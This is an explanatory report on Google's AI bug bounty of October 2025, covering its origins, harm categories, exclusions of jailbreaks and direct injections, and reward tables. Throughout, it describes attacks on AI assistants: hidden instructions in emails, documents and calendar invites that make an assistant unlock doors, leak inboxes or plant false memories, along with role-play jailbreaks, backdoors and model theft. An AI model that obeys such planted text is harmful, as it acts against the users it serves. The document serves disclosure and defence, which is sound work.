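# Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program of October 2025

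## What did Google launch, and what came before it?

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) pays outside researchers who find security flaws in the company's AI products and report them privately. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, security engineering managers at Google, announced it on 6 October 2025 in a blog post that TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes. On the same day, *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presented it together with CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs flaws in code, and version 2.0 of Google's Secure AI Framework, security guidance that now also covers AI agents.

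Google had accepted reports of AI flaws since October 2023 through its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), a bounty for reports of harmful misuse of product features, and had paid more than $430,000 for them. Google uses the name VRP for all its bug bounties. In October 2025 it gave AI reports their own program and rules. The exclusion of jailbreaks, probably the best-known of those rules, dates from 2023, and some of the thinking behind it goes back to 2018.

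### How a bug bounty works

A company that runs a bug bounty lets outsiders attack its products within limits and pays those who find flaws. It first publishes a scope, which lists the products and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. The scope also gives permission to attack those products, so the rules of Google's main program exclude Google-branded sites operated by outside vendors, because Google cannot authorise attacks on other companies' systems.

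Researchers may test only against their own accounts. They may not flood a service with traffic, send spam or phish Google's staff. A researcher who finds a flaw submits it through a private form, with a short demonstration that it works and an explanation of what an attacker could do with it. Security engineers then check whether the flaw is real and serious enough to pursue. If it is, a panel sets the reward at its own discretion, and only the first person to report a given flaw qualifies. Google promises to fix the flaw within a reasonable time, and in exchange the researcher gives it reasonable notice before publishing.

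This procedure depends on an engineer being able to reproduce a flaw and then fix it. It works very well for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another person's browser, but much less well when a user gets a chatbot to swear.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection exploits the way large language models, such as those behind Google's Gemini, receive instructions. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the email that the user wants summarised all reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts are instructions the model should follow.

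In a direct prompt injection, the user types the injected instructions. Suppose developers tell a supermarket's assistant to discuss only recipes, and a customer tells it to ignore that and write a sonnet about tax law. If the assistant writes the sonnet, the injection has worked, but it affects only the customer's own session and harms nobody.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something that the assistant will read for the user. A colleague might add white text on a white background at the end of an email, telling any AI system that summarises the message to finish with a limerick. The recipient never sees the text, but gets a limerick when they ask for a summary. If the hidden text instead told the assistant to forward the recipient's inbox, it would be an attack. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty that covers such cases, it described them as attacker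 text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, and required that the attack succeed at least half the time.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content that its guardrails should block. For example, a user whose chatbot declines to swear might get it to do so by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. Since users normally type jailbreaks themselves, most jailbreaks are also direct prompt injections, and writers often use the terms loosely. For a bounty, the useful distinction is who bears the consequences. The user in this example gets the swearing they asked for, whereas the recipient of the doctored email asked only for a summary.

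### From web flaws to abuse risks

Google opened its first bounty in January 2010, for its Chromium browser (Claburn, *Google Brings Bug Bounty To Web Apps*, 2010). On 1 November of that year it extended the offer to web properties such as YouTube and the social network Orkut (Prince, *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications*, 2010). Google's security staff guessed that they would get about ten valid reports in the first week, and they received 43. By February 2012, more than 200 people had reported over 1,100 genuine issues, 730 of which had earned a reward (Mein, *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research*, 2012). The great majority of the early reporters had never sent Google a bug before it offered money. That is decent evidence that payment attracts people whom goodwill does not, although publicity from the announcement may also have attracted some of them.

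These programs paid for reports of ordinary security flaws. From about 2016, Google also rewarded some reports of techniques for bypassing its defences against abuse, fraud and spam. Brown and Henson (2018) formally invited more of these reports on 15 August 2018 in *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse*. Their examples included defeating the account recovery system at scale and buying things from Google without paying.

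Security flaws and abuse risks need different remedies. A security flaw is a loophole that needs a fix. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. The risk is often inherent in the feature, so the only way to eliminate it would be to remove something users want. Google's example is a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have already joined. The app is working as designed, but without a cap on lookups, a spammer can feed it contact lists indefinitely and compile a large database of users. A quota limits this abuse while keeping the feature.

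Google's triage staff sorted incoming reports into security flaws, significant abuse risks and non-issues, and passed the abuse risks to specialists in its Trust & Safety team. To count as significant, an abuse risk had to threaten privacy or be usable at scale. Google warned that it would probably reject reports with no clear victim, where "the attack only affects the attacker's own user experience".

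It also would not pay for reports of individual pieces of abusive content. Brown and Henson told people to report an offensive post or a spam email through the product concerned, and said that valid bounty reports tend to lead to a change in the product's code. Two years later, Henson and Hupa (2020) repeated the condition in *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers*. They counted more than 750 previously unknown abuse risks by then, and highlighted Martin Vigo's work showing how an attacker might try to discover the dial-in numbers and PINs of Google Meet meetings.

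Google's rules from before it had a chatbot made a jailbreak look like a poor candidate for a reward, because it affects the user's own session and produces content. But Google could have decided either way, since a jailbreak that works for anyone who copies it is a technique for getting around a safeguard, and Brown and Henson had asked for such techniques.

### The criteria of October 2023

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find vulnerabilities in AI systems. In August they joined a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people probed generative AI systems for problems. On 26 October, Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that Google would extend its bounties to generative AI. They wrote that generative AI raises different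 concerns from traditional digital security, and named unfair bias, model manipulation and hallucinations (a model's false statements). The criteria that Google (2023) published the same day were narrower than this list. They covered model manipulation, explicitly excluded hallucinations and did not mention bias.

Google sorted AI flaws into five types of attack, drawing on exercises by its AI Red Team, whose staff attack the company's own systems to test them.

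Prompt attacks came first on the list. Google offered to pay for injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets, and for injections into any tool whose answers are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Indirect prompt injection is the obvious way to do either, though Google did not use the term. Google would also pay a user who extracted a product's preamble, the opening instructions that developers give the model, but only if it contained sensitive information. It would not pay for "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", and it gave jailbreaks as the example. People could report those through a separate channel that its generative AI products already had. The exclusion thus depended on whose session was affected, much as the abuse rules had depended on whether anyone besides the attacker was affected.

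Training data extraction relies on the fact that a model can sometimes repeat passages of its training text word for word. An attacker who hits on the right prompt might recover somebody's private details. Google accepted extraction of sensitive, non-public material and declined extraction of anything public or harmless. (It gave "membership inference" as another name for this attack. Researchers usually keep that term for the more modest feat of working out whether a given record was in the training data at all.)

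Manipulating a model means covertly changing its behaviour. An attacker may plant a backdoor, a specific input that triggers behaviour the attacker chose, or tamper with the training data to steer the model's output to other people. Google accepted reports of both, but only if the product used the model's output to change the state of a victim's account or data. A tampered model that just gave the public odd answers did not qualify in this category.

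An adversarial perturbation is an input that makes a model err in a predictable but highly unexpected way. For example, adding a few bytes to a malicious file could make a malware filter pass it as safe. Google wanted cases like this, where an adversary can reliably fool a security control and gain from it, rather than wrong answers with no feasible path to harm.

The program counted a finding as model theft only if the researcher obtained a confidential model's exact architecture or exact weights, not an approximate copy. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

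A flaw outside the five types could still qualify if it clearly met the general tests for a security or abuse issue. Google ruled out copyright complaints, problems it already knew about, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer is on the web. The argument for that last exclusion, unlike the one about sessions, is that there may be a victim but the AI product has not made that victim worse off.

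These criteria lasted. In March 2025 Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained the same table, almost word for word.

### What other companies had tried

Twitter had already paid outsiders to find faults in a model's behaviour that arise without an attacker. It ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty from 30 July to 6 August 2021, in connection with DEF CON (Twitter, 2021). The bounty covered Twitter's saliency model, which predicted the most eye-catching point in a picture so that the site could crop around it. Twitter had largely abandoned the model after it showed racial and gender biases. Entrants received the model and its code, devised their own ways of assessing harm, and submitted their results to a panel of judges. The top prize was $3,500 (The Next Web, *Why Twitter wants ethical hackers to fix its algorithmic biases*, 2021), and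 the company gave out $7,000 in all (Tech Brew, 2021).

This was a contest, though, and Twitter described it as a one-off. Judges in a contest can rank entries that have no right answer, and the organiser knows the total payout in advance. The operator of a standing bounty has to accept or reject each submission for as long as the programme stays open. Twitter kept the contest separate from its regular security bounty, where it warned that it would close any bias report as not applicable.

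OpenAI (2023) opened a standing bounty on 11 April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programs for others, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It covered the security of ChatGPT, the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models, and related systems. The content of prompts and responses was out of scope unless it had a security impact that OpenAI could directly verify. According to the program's rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and dealing with them often takes substantial research. Google's criteria six months later depended instead on whether there was a victim. The OpenAI program also forbade researchers to publish what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called that "shortsighted", because the public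 would not hear of risks that the company chose to leave unfixed.

Microsoft launched its program on 12 October 2023, according to its own revision history, two weeks before Google published its criteria. Microsoft (2023) announced the program at its BlueHat security conference, offering up to $15,000 for flaws in the AI-powered version of Bing on the web, in the Edge browser, and in the Start and Skype mobile apps. Some of the eligible flaws were conventional, such as gaining access to chat histories. But ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* also lists bypassing Bing chat's restrictions on behaviour or session length, which comes close to paying for a jailbreak. If Microsoft did accept jailbreaks at first, it had stopped by December 2024. Its top award had by then risen to $30,000, and its rules excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker,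 as well as inaccurate or offensive replies. The three standing programs now had much the same exclusions, though OpenAI had its own reasons for them.

### Why a separate program

According to TechRadar, Parsons and Bennett called the extension of the Abuse VRP to AI "a huge success" but conceded that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that there had been confusion about how Google handles AI-related abuse issues.

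Under the older rules, a prompt injection that leaked a victim's email could count as either a security flaw or an abuse risk. Google's main program based rewards on the type of flaw and the sensitivity of the site, while its Abuse VRP based them on the probability and impact of an attack. The AI criteria were part of the abuse rules but invited reports of both kinds, so researchers could not easily tell in advance which scale would apply.

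Some evidence from outside the company partly supports Google's account. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025, shortly before Google's launch. They found that people who discover a flaw often do not know what to report or where. However, the channels that researchers tended not to know about were OpenAI's and Anthropic's in particular, and the paper cites Google as a company that does clarify its scope, though with limits.

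Kotsovinos and Flynn promised to replace Google's separate rules and reward tables for AI issues with a single set, and directed concerns about content to the feedback function inside each product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the changes drew on feedback from researchers who had taken part in the Abuse VRP. One panel would now review all the rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the panel would pay the highest sum allowed by either the abuse table or the security table.

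## Which AI flaws count as security bugs, and which do not?

The AI VRP accepts only reports of AI issues, which Google defines as flaws where interaction with a large language model or another generative AI system is an integral part, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a hidden sentence in an email gets Gemini to forward the recipient's messages, that is an AI issue, because the attack works only when a model reads the sentence. If the attacker instead steals the messages through a faulty login page, the report presumably belongs in Google's main program, even if the page leads to a chatbot. AI flaws in the Chrome browser belong in Chrome's own bounty program, which added reward categories for them in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

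An AI issue earns a reward only if it also causes a kind of harm that Google pays for. Google lists eight kinds, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that the list is not exhaustive, so researchers can still seek a reward for an issue that causes another kind.

### The eight categories

TechRadar reports that Google labels the categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The S and A evidently stand for security and abuse, the two kinds of report that the program combined.

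Rogue actions (S1) are attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes Google's example, an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* describes a milder case, in which an attacker uses a doctored calendar entry to open smart shutters and switch lights on and off. Open shutters might help a burglar, but the security impact of switching lights is less clear, and the panel that sets rewards will have to decide how much impact is enough.

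Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) means leaking sensitive information without the user's approval. In Google's example, an injection makes an assistant summarise all of the victim's email and send the summary to the attacker. An attack like this may not change anything in the account, and the victim may never notice it.

SecurityWeek describes the other six categories. Phishing enablement (A1) covers attacks that help trick people into handing over passwords or other secrets. The attacker has to inject HTML, the code that lays out a web page, into a Google-branded site so that it stays there and other users see it. Google pays only if the site has no warning about user-generated content and the attack would be convincing. A fake login form is more believable on a page that appears to be Google's own.

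Model theft (A2) means exfiltrating a model's parameters, or weights.

In context manipulation (A3), an attacker makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment. An assistant's context is the material it uses to answer, which can include facts saved from earlier conversations. If an attacker plants something there through an email, it may influence the assistant's answers long after the victim deletes the email.

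Access control bypass (A4) also gives an attacker data they had no right to see. Since S2 already covers sensitive data, A4 presumably covers data whose exposure does less damage.

Unauthorized product usage (A5) means enabling features on Google's servers without permission. An example would be turning on a subscriber-only feature from a free account. Like model theft, this harms Google itself, so a flaw can qualify without harming any individual user.

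Cross-user denial of service (A6) means persistently stopping a product from working for someone else. A shared document that permanently stopped a colleague's assistant from replying would qualify. Crashing your own session would not, nor would a fault that clears when the colleague reloads the page.

### What the program excludes

Google does not pay for direct prompt injections, jailbreaks, alignment issues or other content issues such as hallucinations. An alignment issue, broadly, is a case where a model behaves in a way its developers did not intend, even if nobody has attacked it. For example, a chatbot might praise every business plan it reads.

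Google's program excludes only direct prompt injections. An indirect injection qualifies if it causes one of the listed harms to a victim. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections are out of scope, without saying which kind. Taken literally, their reports are wrong, because Google's examples of a rogue action and of data exfiltration are both prompt injections.

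However, an attack does not qualify just because it is indirect. The hidden request for a limerick arguably has a victim, but it fits none of the eight categories because it leaks nothing and does not change the account.

Some cases in between are hard to classify. For example, the hidden text could make the summary falsely warn the reader that their account is at risk and tell them to call a fraudster's number. This could plausibly lead to serious loss, but the assistant has not changed or leaked anything, and a false sentence in one person's summary is not HTML that persists on a site and reaches other users. Under the program's categories, the panel could either accept the report as an unlisted kind of harm or treat it as a content issue.

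### From techniques to outcomes

Google sorted its 2023 list mainly by the attacker's technique: prompt attacks, training data extraction, model manipulation and adversarial perturbation. Only model theft was named for what the attacker ends up with. Nearly all the 2025 categories describe the result of an attack.

The change is smaller than it looks, because Google (2023) had already set conditions on the results of most techniques, such as requiring a change to a victim's account or data. In 2025 Google in effect turned those conditions into the categories. A researcher who uses a doctored document to make an AI unlock a door no longer has to work out which technique the attack used, and Google does not need a new category for each new technique.

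But the eight new categories do not name training data extraction or the extraction of a product's preamble (its system prompt), both of which Google accepted in 2023 if they exposed sensitive information. A person's private details recovered from training data might count as sensitive data exfiltration, and extracting a confidential system prompt might count as an access control bypass. The list is open-ended, so Google could still accept both techniques, but researchers can no longer be sure in advance that it will.

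Adversarial perturbation might not even count as an AI issue under the new definition when it targets a malware filter, because many of these filters are classifiers, which sort inputs and generate nothing. A flaw that lets an attacker fool one could still be an ordinary security flaw.

Google's review of 2025 mentions the clearer rules that came with the launch but no later revision of them. In October 2026, Google stopped taking some bounty reports after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. That pause applied to product vulnerabilities in the separate bounty for open-source software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

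### Four cases

Suppose a stranger sends someone a document with a hidden instruction to unlock the front door. The recipient asks an AI assistant to summarise the document, and the assistant unlocks the door. This is a rogue action because the stranger has used the assistant to change the state of the recipient's home without permission. If the recipient had typed the same instruction, there would be no security bug to report, because they are allowed to unlock their own door.

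In the second case, the hidden instruction makes the assistant summarise the victim's inbox and send the summary to the stranger. This qualifies as sensitive data exfiltration because the summary reached someone the victim had not approved. If the assistant had shown the summary only to the victim, it would still have followed the stranger's instruction, but it would not have leaked anything.

Google excludes jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes Gemini into writing something that its guardrails should block. This applies however offensive the text is and however reliably the trick works for others. The user asked for the text and received it, and nobody else's account or data is involved. Users can report jailbreaks through Gemini's feedback function.

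The last case is a calendar invitation that plants a false memory in the victim's assistant, such as a new address for the victim's accountant. This is context manipulation, and it qualifies because the false memory lasts, even though nothing has leaked and the assistant may not have done anything yet. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants, using indirect injections in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They treated permanent memory poisoning and short-term context poisoning as separate classes of threat. Only the permanent kind clearly fits A3. Short-term poisoning would have to cause another listed harm, such as making the assistant leak a file, before the conversation ended. If the false address later led the assistant to send the victim's tax return to a criminal, the invitation would also have caused data exfiltration.

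### Are Google's reasons good ones?

SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a bounty is not "the right format" for content issues. A bounty is meant to attract reports of security and abuse flaws and reward them promptly. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that fixing a content problem requires long-term safety training across the whole model. To diagnose the problem, Google's safety teams need details such as the user's context and the model version, which the feedback function records.

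The point about metadata is the weaker of the two, because a bounty form could ask for the model version, and Google could pay for reports sent through the feedback function. The need for metadata explains where Google wants the reports sent, but not why it doesn't pay for them.

The argument from training is better. Once an engineer fixes a cross-site scripting flaw, it is gone, and anyone who reports it afterwards is too late. But if Google trains a model to stop swearing as a pirate, somebody will try a similar character, and a program that pays only the first reporter must decide each time whether that is a new flaw. The safety team can also learn little from a single transcript about how widespread the weakness is. Google has also conceded that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", as quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and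 Li, 2025).

But much the same is true of indirect prompt injection, for which Google does pay. Fixing one doctored email does not fix the next. Engineers can still limit the damage without fixing the model, by making the assistant ask for confirmation before it unlocks a door, or by stopping it from emailing strangers while it is reading a stranger's document. Google had long paid for reports of abuse risks on the same basis, although it considered many of them inherent to product features. The lack of a complete fix therefore cannot be Google's whole reason for excluding jailbreaks. It matters more that a jailbreak usually has no victim, and that engineers have no account or device to protect.

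This reasoning works for swearing and sonnets, but less well for a jailbreak that gets a model to give real help with a biological weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session and never agreed to the risk. Google's 2023 criteria dealt with part of this problem by excluding harmful answers that were already available elsewhere, but the problem remains for harmful answers that are not.

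### Bounties that pay for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered bounties for jailbreaks. Anthropic's focuses on universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI has run bounties on its safeguards against biological misuse. One covers its GPT-5.5 model and invites researchers with expertise in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000*.

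These bounties avoid much of what Google objects to. They concentrate on the gravest misuse, which keeps out the many complaints about rude or mistaken replies. They also require a jailbreak to be universal, so a researcher has to show that the safeguard fails in general. That evidence is far more useful to engineers than one bad answer and much harder to produce by rewording somebody else's prompt. It also helps if the safeguard includes a separate filter that checks questions and answers, because a company can adjust the filter without retraining the model.

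OpenAI also has a broader bounty for abuse and safety risks. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $7,500 for design flaws that could lead to material harm, including ways around OpenAI's protections against abuse. To earn the top reward, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend steps to deal with it.

Google's arguments are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak in a standing program, but they don't justify rejecting a narrow bounty for the most dangerous ones, which Google could run alongside the AI VRP.

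### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 vendors of products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a technology research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the vendors' websites and search engines. For 96 vendors, or 36%, they found no channel for reporting flaws. About 40% offered paid bounties. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

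The researchers divided the AI-related parts of those 48 policies into 422 passages and coded them by theme. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The team then counted how often the policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope. This selection from their counts runs from the most accepted to the least:

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
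|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are acceptances as a share of the policies' mentions of each flaw, and the counts are small. The 27% for jailbreaks is three acceptances out of 11 mentions, in a sample of 264 vendors. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one acceptance out of seven mentions is 14%. The 17% may come from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions. The count for prompt injection does not separate direct from indirect attacks, so it cannot show how many vendors draw the line where Google does.

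Even so, vendors generally accept flaws defined by a broken security property, such as access to another customer's data, much more readily than those defined by a model's output. Their policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so Google's reorganisation of its list around outcomes that October brought it closer to what vendors already accepted most consistently.

Vendors' reasons for excluding flaws differ somewhat from Google's. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the flaws could not be reproduced consistently, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two, including OpenAI, said the flaws could not be patched. Ten vendors accept reports of harmful output, which shows that some companies think they can judge such reports. Priceline, the travel company, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit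 "in a meaningful way".

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The real gap is probably smaller, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, and a company can fix a technical flaw without the public hearing of it. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they do not conclude that vendors should pay for content reports. Google's feedback function provides a reporting channel but gives outsiders no data.

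## How much does the program pay?

Google sets the reward for an AI flaw mainly by the harm it causes and the product it affects. Base rewards go up to $20,000, and bonuses for a thorough or original report can bring the total to $30,000.

### The three product tiers

Google sorts its AI products into three tiers, as SecurityWeek reports. The flagship tier consists of the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core applications of Workspace, Google's office suite. These core applications include Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). The standard tier contains AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models; Jules, an agent that writes code; and less central Workspace applications, such as NotebookLM, which answers questions about a user's documents. AI features in Google's remaining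 products belong to the "other" tier, with certain exceptions.

Flagship products earn the highest rewards. They have far more users, and some are easier for outsiders to reach. Anyone can give Gmail's assistant text to read by emailing the user, whereas most of the text in AI Studio comes from the developer using it.

### The reward table

The highest base rewards in press reports of the launch are as follows, with a dash where the reports give no figure.

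| Category | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | $20,000 | $15,000 | – |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Phishing enablement, model theft, context manipulation | $5,000 | – | – |
| Access control bypass, unauthorized product usage | Below $5,000 | – | – |
| Cross-user denial of service | Below $5,000 | $100 | – |

The figures for rogue actions and data exfiltration come from SecurityWeek. McDade gives $5,000 as the limit for phishing enablement and model theft. Particle's *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the same limit for context manipulation and a lower one for the last three categories. These limits are for whole categories, so they presumably apply to the flagship tier.

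Rewards drop most steeply below data exfiltration. Leaking a victim's email can earn three times as much as planting a lasting falsehood in the victim's assistant. Exfiltration pays the same in flagship and standard products, so a researcher who gets Jules to leak a company's unreleased code could earn as much as one who gets Gmail's assistant to leak an inbox.

The AI VRP pays at most $5,000 for a way to steal a model's weights, which cost vastly more to produce and which Google called a high priority to protect in its older rules. That limit applies only to thefts in which interaction with a model is an integral part. A way to run code on a Google server and copy the weights would count as a conventional flaw, and Google's main program offered up to $101,010 for that kind of access in early 2025.

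Press accounts differ on the smallest reward. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* reproduces a report that gives the range as $500 to $30,000. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) traces a minimum of $100 to the entry in Google's table for denial of service in standard products, and SQ Magazine also gives $100. The $100 figure is therefore better supported, though $500 may be the minimum for flagship products. If $100 is the lowest sum in the table, a denial-of-service flaw in the "other" tier must earn either $100 or no money.

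### Multipliers and the panel

The panel adjusts the base reward for the quality and novelty of the report. Miliani quotes Google as saying that it adopted the same multipliers for both as in its main program, and that they could raise a single reward to $30,000. For a rogue action in a flagship product, that means a combined factor of 1.5:

$20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

Under Google's main rules, as of February 2025, a good-quality report earns the base reward. It describes the flaw accurately, demonstrates it, gives steps to reproduce it and analyses its impact. An exceptional report also explains the root cause, so that Google can look for similar flaws, and proposes a patch or another effective remedy. An outsider cannot patch Gemini, but could suggest where it should ask the user for confirmation.

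The February rules multiplied the reward by 1.5 for exceptional quality and by 0.5 for low quality. They had no multiplier for novelty, so Google must have revised them before it launched the AI VRP. It probably reduced the quality bonus at the same time, because a factor of 1.5 for quality alone would already take the top reward to $30,000 and leave nothing for novelty. The penalty for a poor report matters too. If Google kept the low-quality multiplier of 0.5, a $15,000 reward falls to $7,500:

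$15,000 × 0.5 = $7,500

The February rules also let the panel downgrade a reward, for example if the attacker needed prior access to the victim's resources or if the victim had to do a lot for the attack to work. If the AI panel does the same, the second condition could reduce the reward for many indirect prompt injections, since the victim often has to ask the assistant to read the doctored material. But the panel might reasonably ignore a request as ordinary as summarizing an email.

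According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, the panel for the main program consists of senior members of the product security team, who meet every week and start with the most dangerous attack they can devise from each reported flaw. Under the main rules, however, the panel judges the impact that researchers report, not merely potential impact. In practice, a researcher has to show that a flaw does real harm but doesn't have to work out everything an attacker could do with it. Google says it routinely pays more for well-written reports in which the researcher missed part of the impact.

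If a report on an AI product qualifies as both an abuse issue and a security flaw, the panel pays the higher amount, so researchers no longer lose money by choosing the wrong label. For example, a doctored email might plant a false instruction in an assistant's memory that later makes the assistant send the victim's files to a stranger. The attack would earn up to $5,000 before any bonus as context manipulation in a flagship product, but up to $15,000 as data exfiltration, so the panel would pay for it as data exfiltration.

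Researchers can give their reward to charity, and Google will double the donation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A top reward of $30,000 would then become a $60,000 donation.

### The earlier abuse grid

Until October 2025, Google set rewards for abuse risks, including those in AI products, by a grid of probability and impact. These were the amounts in early 2025:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
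|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Credit only |

(The odd sums are a hackers' joke. The digits 1337 spell "leet", short for elite.)

Under the old rules, the panel judged impact by the likely loss of privacy or money and the number of users at risk. It judged probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to their device, and by how likely the victim was to notice. Researchers had to guess both judgements to estimate a reward, and moving from high to medium on both cut the maximum from $13,337 to $1,337. Under the new rules, researchers can look up the harm and the product, so the starting point is much easier to predict, although the panel still has discretion.

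The new maximum of $20,000 is about 50% higher than the old one, but rewards did not rise for every kind of AI flaw. Under the old grid, an attack that persistently manipulated many users' assistants could in principle have earned $13,337 if the panel rated both its probability and its impact as high. Context manipulation now earns at most $5,000 before bonuses, unless the attack also falls into a better-paid category. The change favours attacks that directly alter accounts or leak sensitive data.

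### Chrome and other Google bounties

Google pays far more for the most difficult attacks on its Chrome browser. In a full exploit chain, an attacker combines several flaws so that a malicious web page breaks out of the sandbox, the restricted environment where Chrome runs it. Google paid rewards of $250,000 for such chains in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. That is more than eight times the most a researcher can earn for one report in the AI VRP.

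Google cut its rewards for ordinary Chrome flaws in May 2026 after AI tools produced a surge of submissions. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives the new base reward for a memory safety flaw as $500, while a full chain could still earn $250,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October Google raised the base to $2,000 and introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs. A rogue action in Gemini can therefore earn ten times the base reward for a memory safety flaw in Chrome, but far less than a full chain.

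Google has since also offered the same top reward for finding architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in Google's cloud (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

These attacks all target software that many people depend on, and they usually take great skill. Comparing flaws that do the same harm is more revealing. In early 2025, Google's main program offered $20,000 to $50,000 for logic flaws that exposed users' confidential or sensitive personal data on its most sensitive sites. Such a flaw might let an attacker open other people's records by changing a number in a web address. The base reward for a flaw that exposes similar data through an AI feature is at most $15,000.

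A plausible reason for the difference is that exploiting a faulty access check usually works every time and against any account, whereas an injection works only if the assistant reads the attacker's text and the model follows it. But an unreliable attack can still take little effort to repeat across many inboxes, and a data leak does the victim no less harm when an AI feature causes it.

### What Google has paid

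Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws by the time it launched the program in October 2025. It is unclear what that sum includes. In April 2025, the company held its first invitation-only hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo. According to Google, researchers there filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000.

The average payment was roughly $5,700 a report. At a similar event in June for Google's cloud products, researchers earned $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 a report. The cloud program's higher reward rates may explain the difference as much as the seriousness of the flaws does.

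If the $430,000 includes all the Tokyo rewards, everyone else who reported an AI flaw during those two years received about $30,000 in total. If it includes none of them, Google had paid more than $830,000 for reports of AI flaws before the launch. Google does not say how much of the Tokyo money is included, and its later figures do not make this clear.

Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025. The AI VRP, which opened in October, accounted for $390,000 of this according to heise online and $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. SecurityWeek attributes the full $890,000 to the AI VRP, but that cannot be right if the total includes rewards from the Tokyo event, which Google held six months before the program existed.

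Subtracting the AI VRP's share leaves $500,000 or $540,000 for other AI rewards in 2025. Either amount is more than the $430,000 Google reported for the two years up to the launch. The $430,000 could still include the Tokyo rewards if Google paid after October for some earlier reports, or if the annual total includes AI flaws that other programs handled.

If the $430,000 excludes the Tokyo money, other AI reports would account for only $100,000 to $140,000 of the 2025 money outside the AI VRP, and Google would have had to pay about $290,000 to $330,000 for AI flaws in 2024 and the last weeks of 2023. Yet the entire Abuse VRP, which also covered products without AI, paid just over $290,000 in 2024, according to Google (2025). Nearly all of that would have had to go to AI reports, unless Google paid for some of them through its security programs. The $430,000 may well include only part of the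 Tokyo money.

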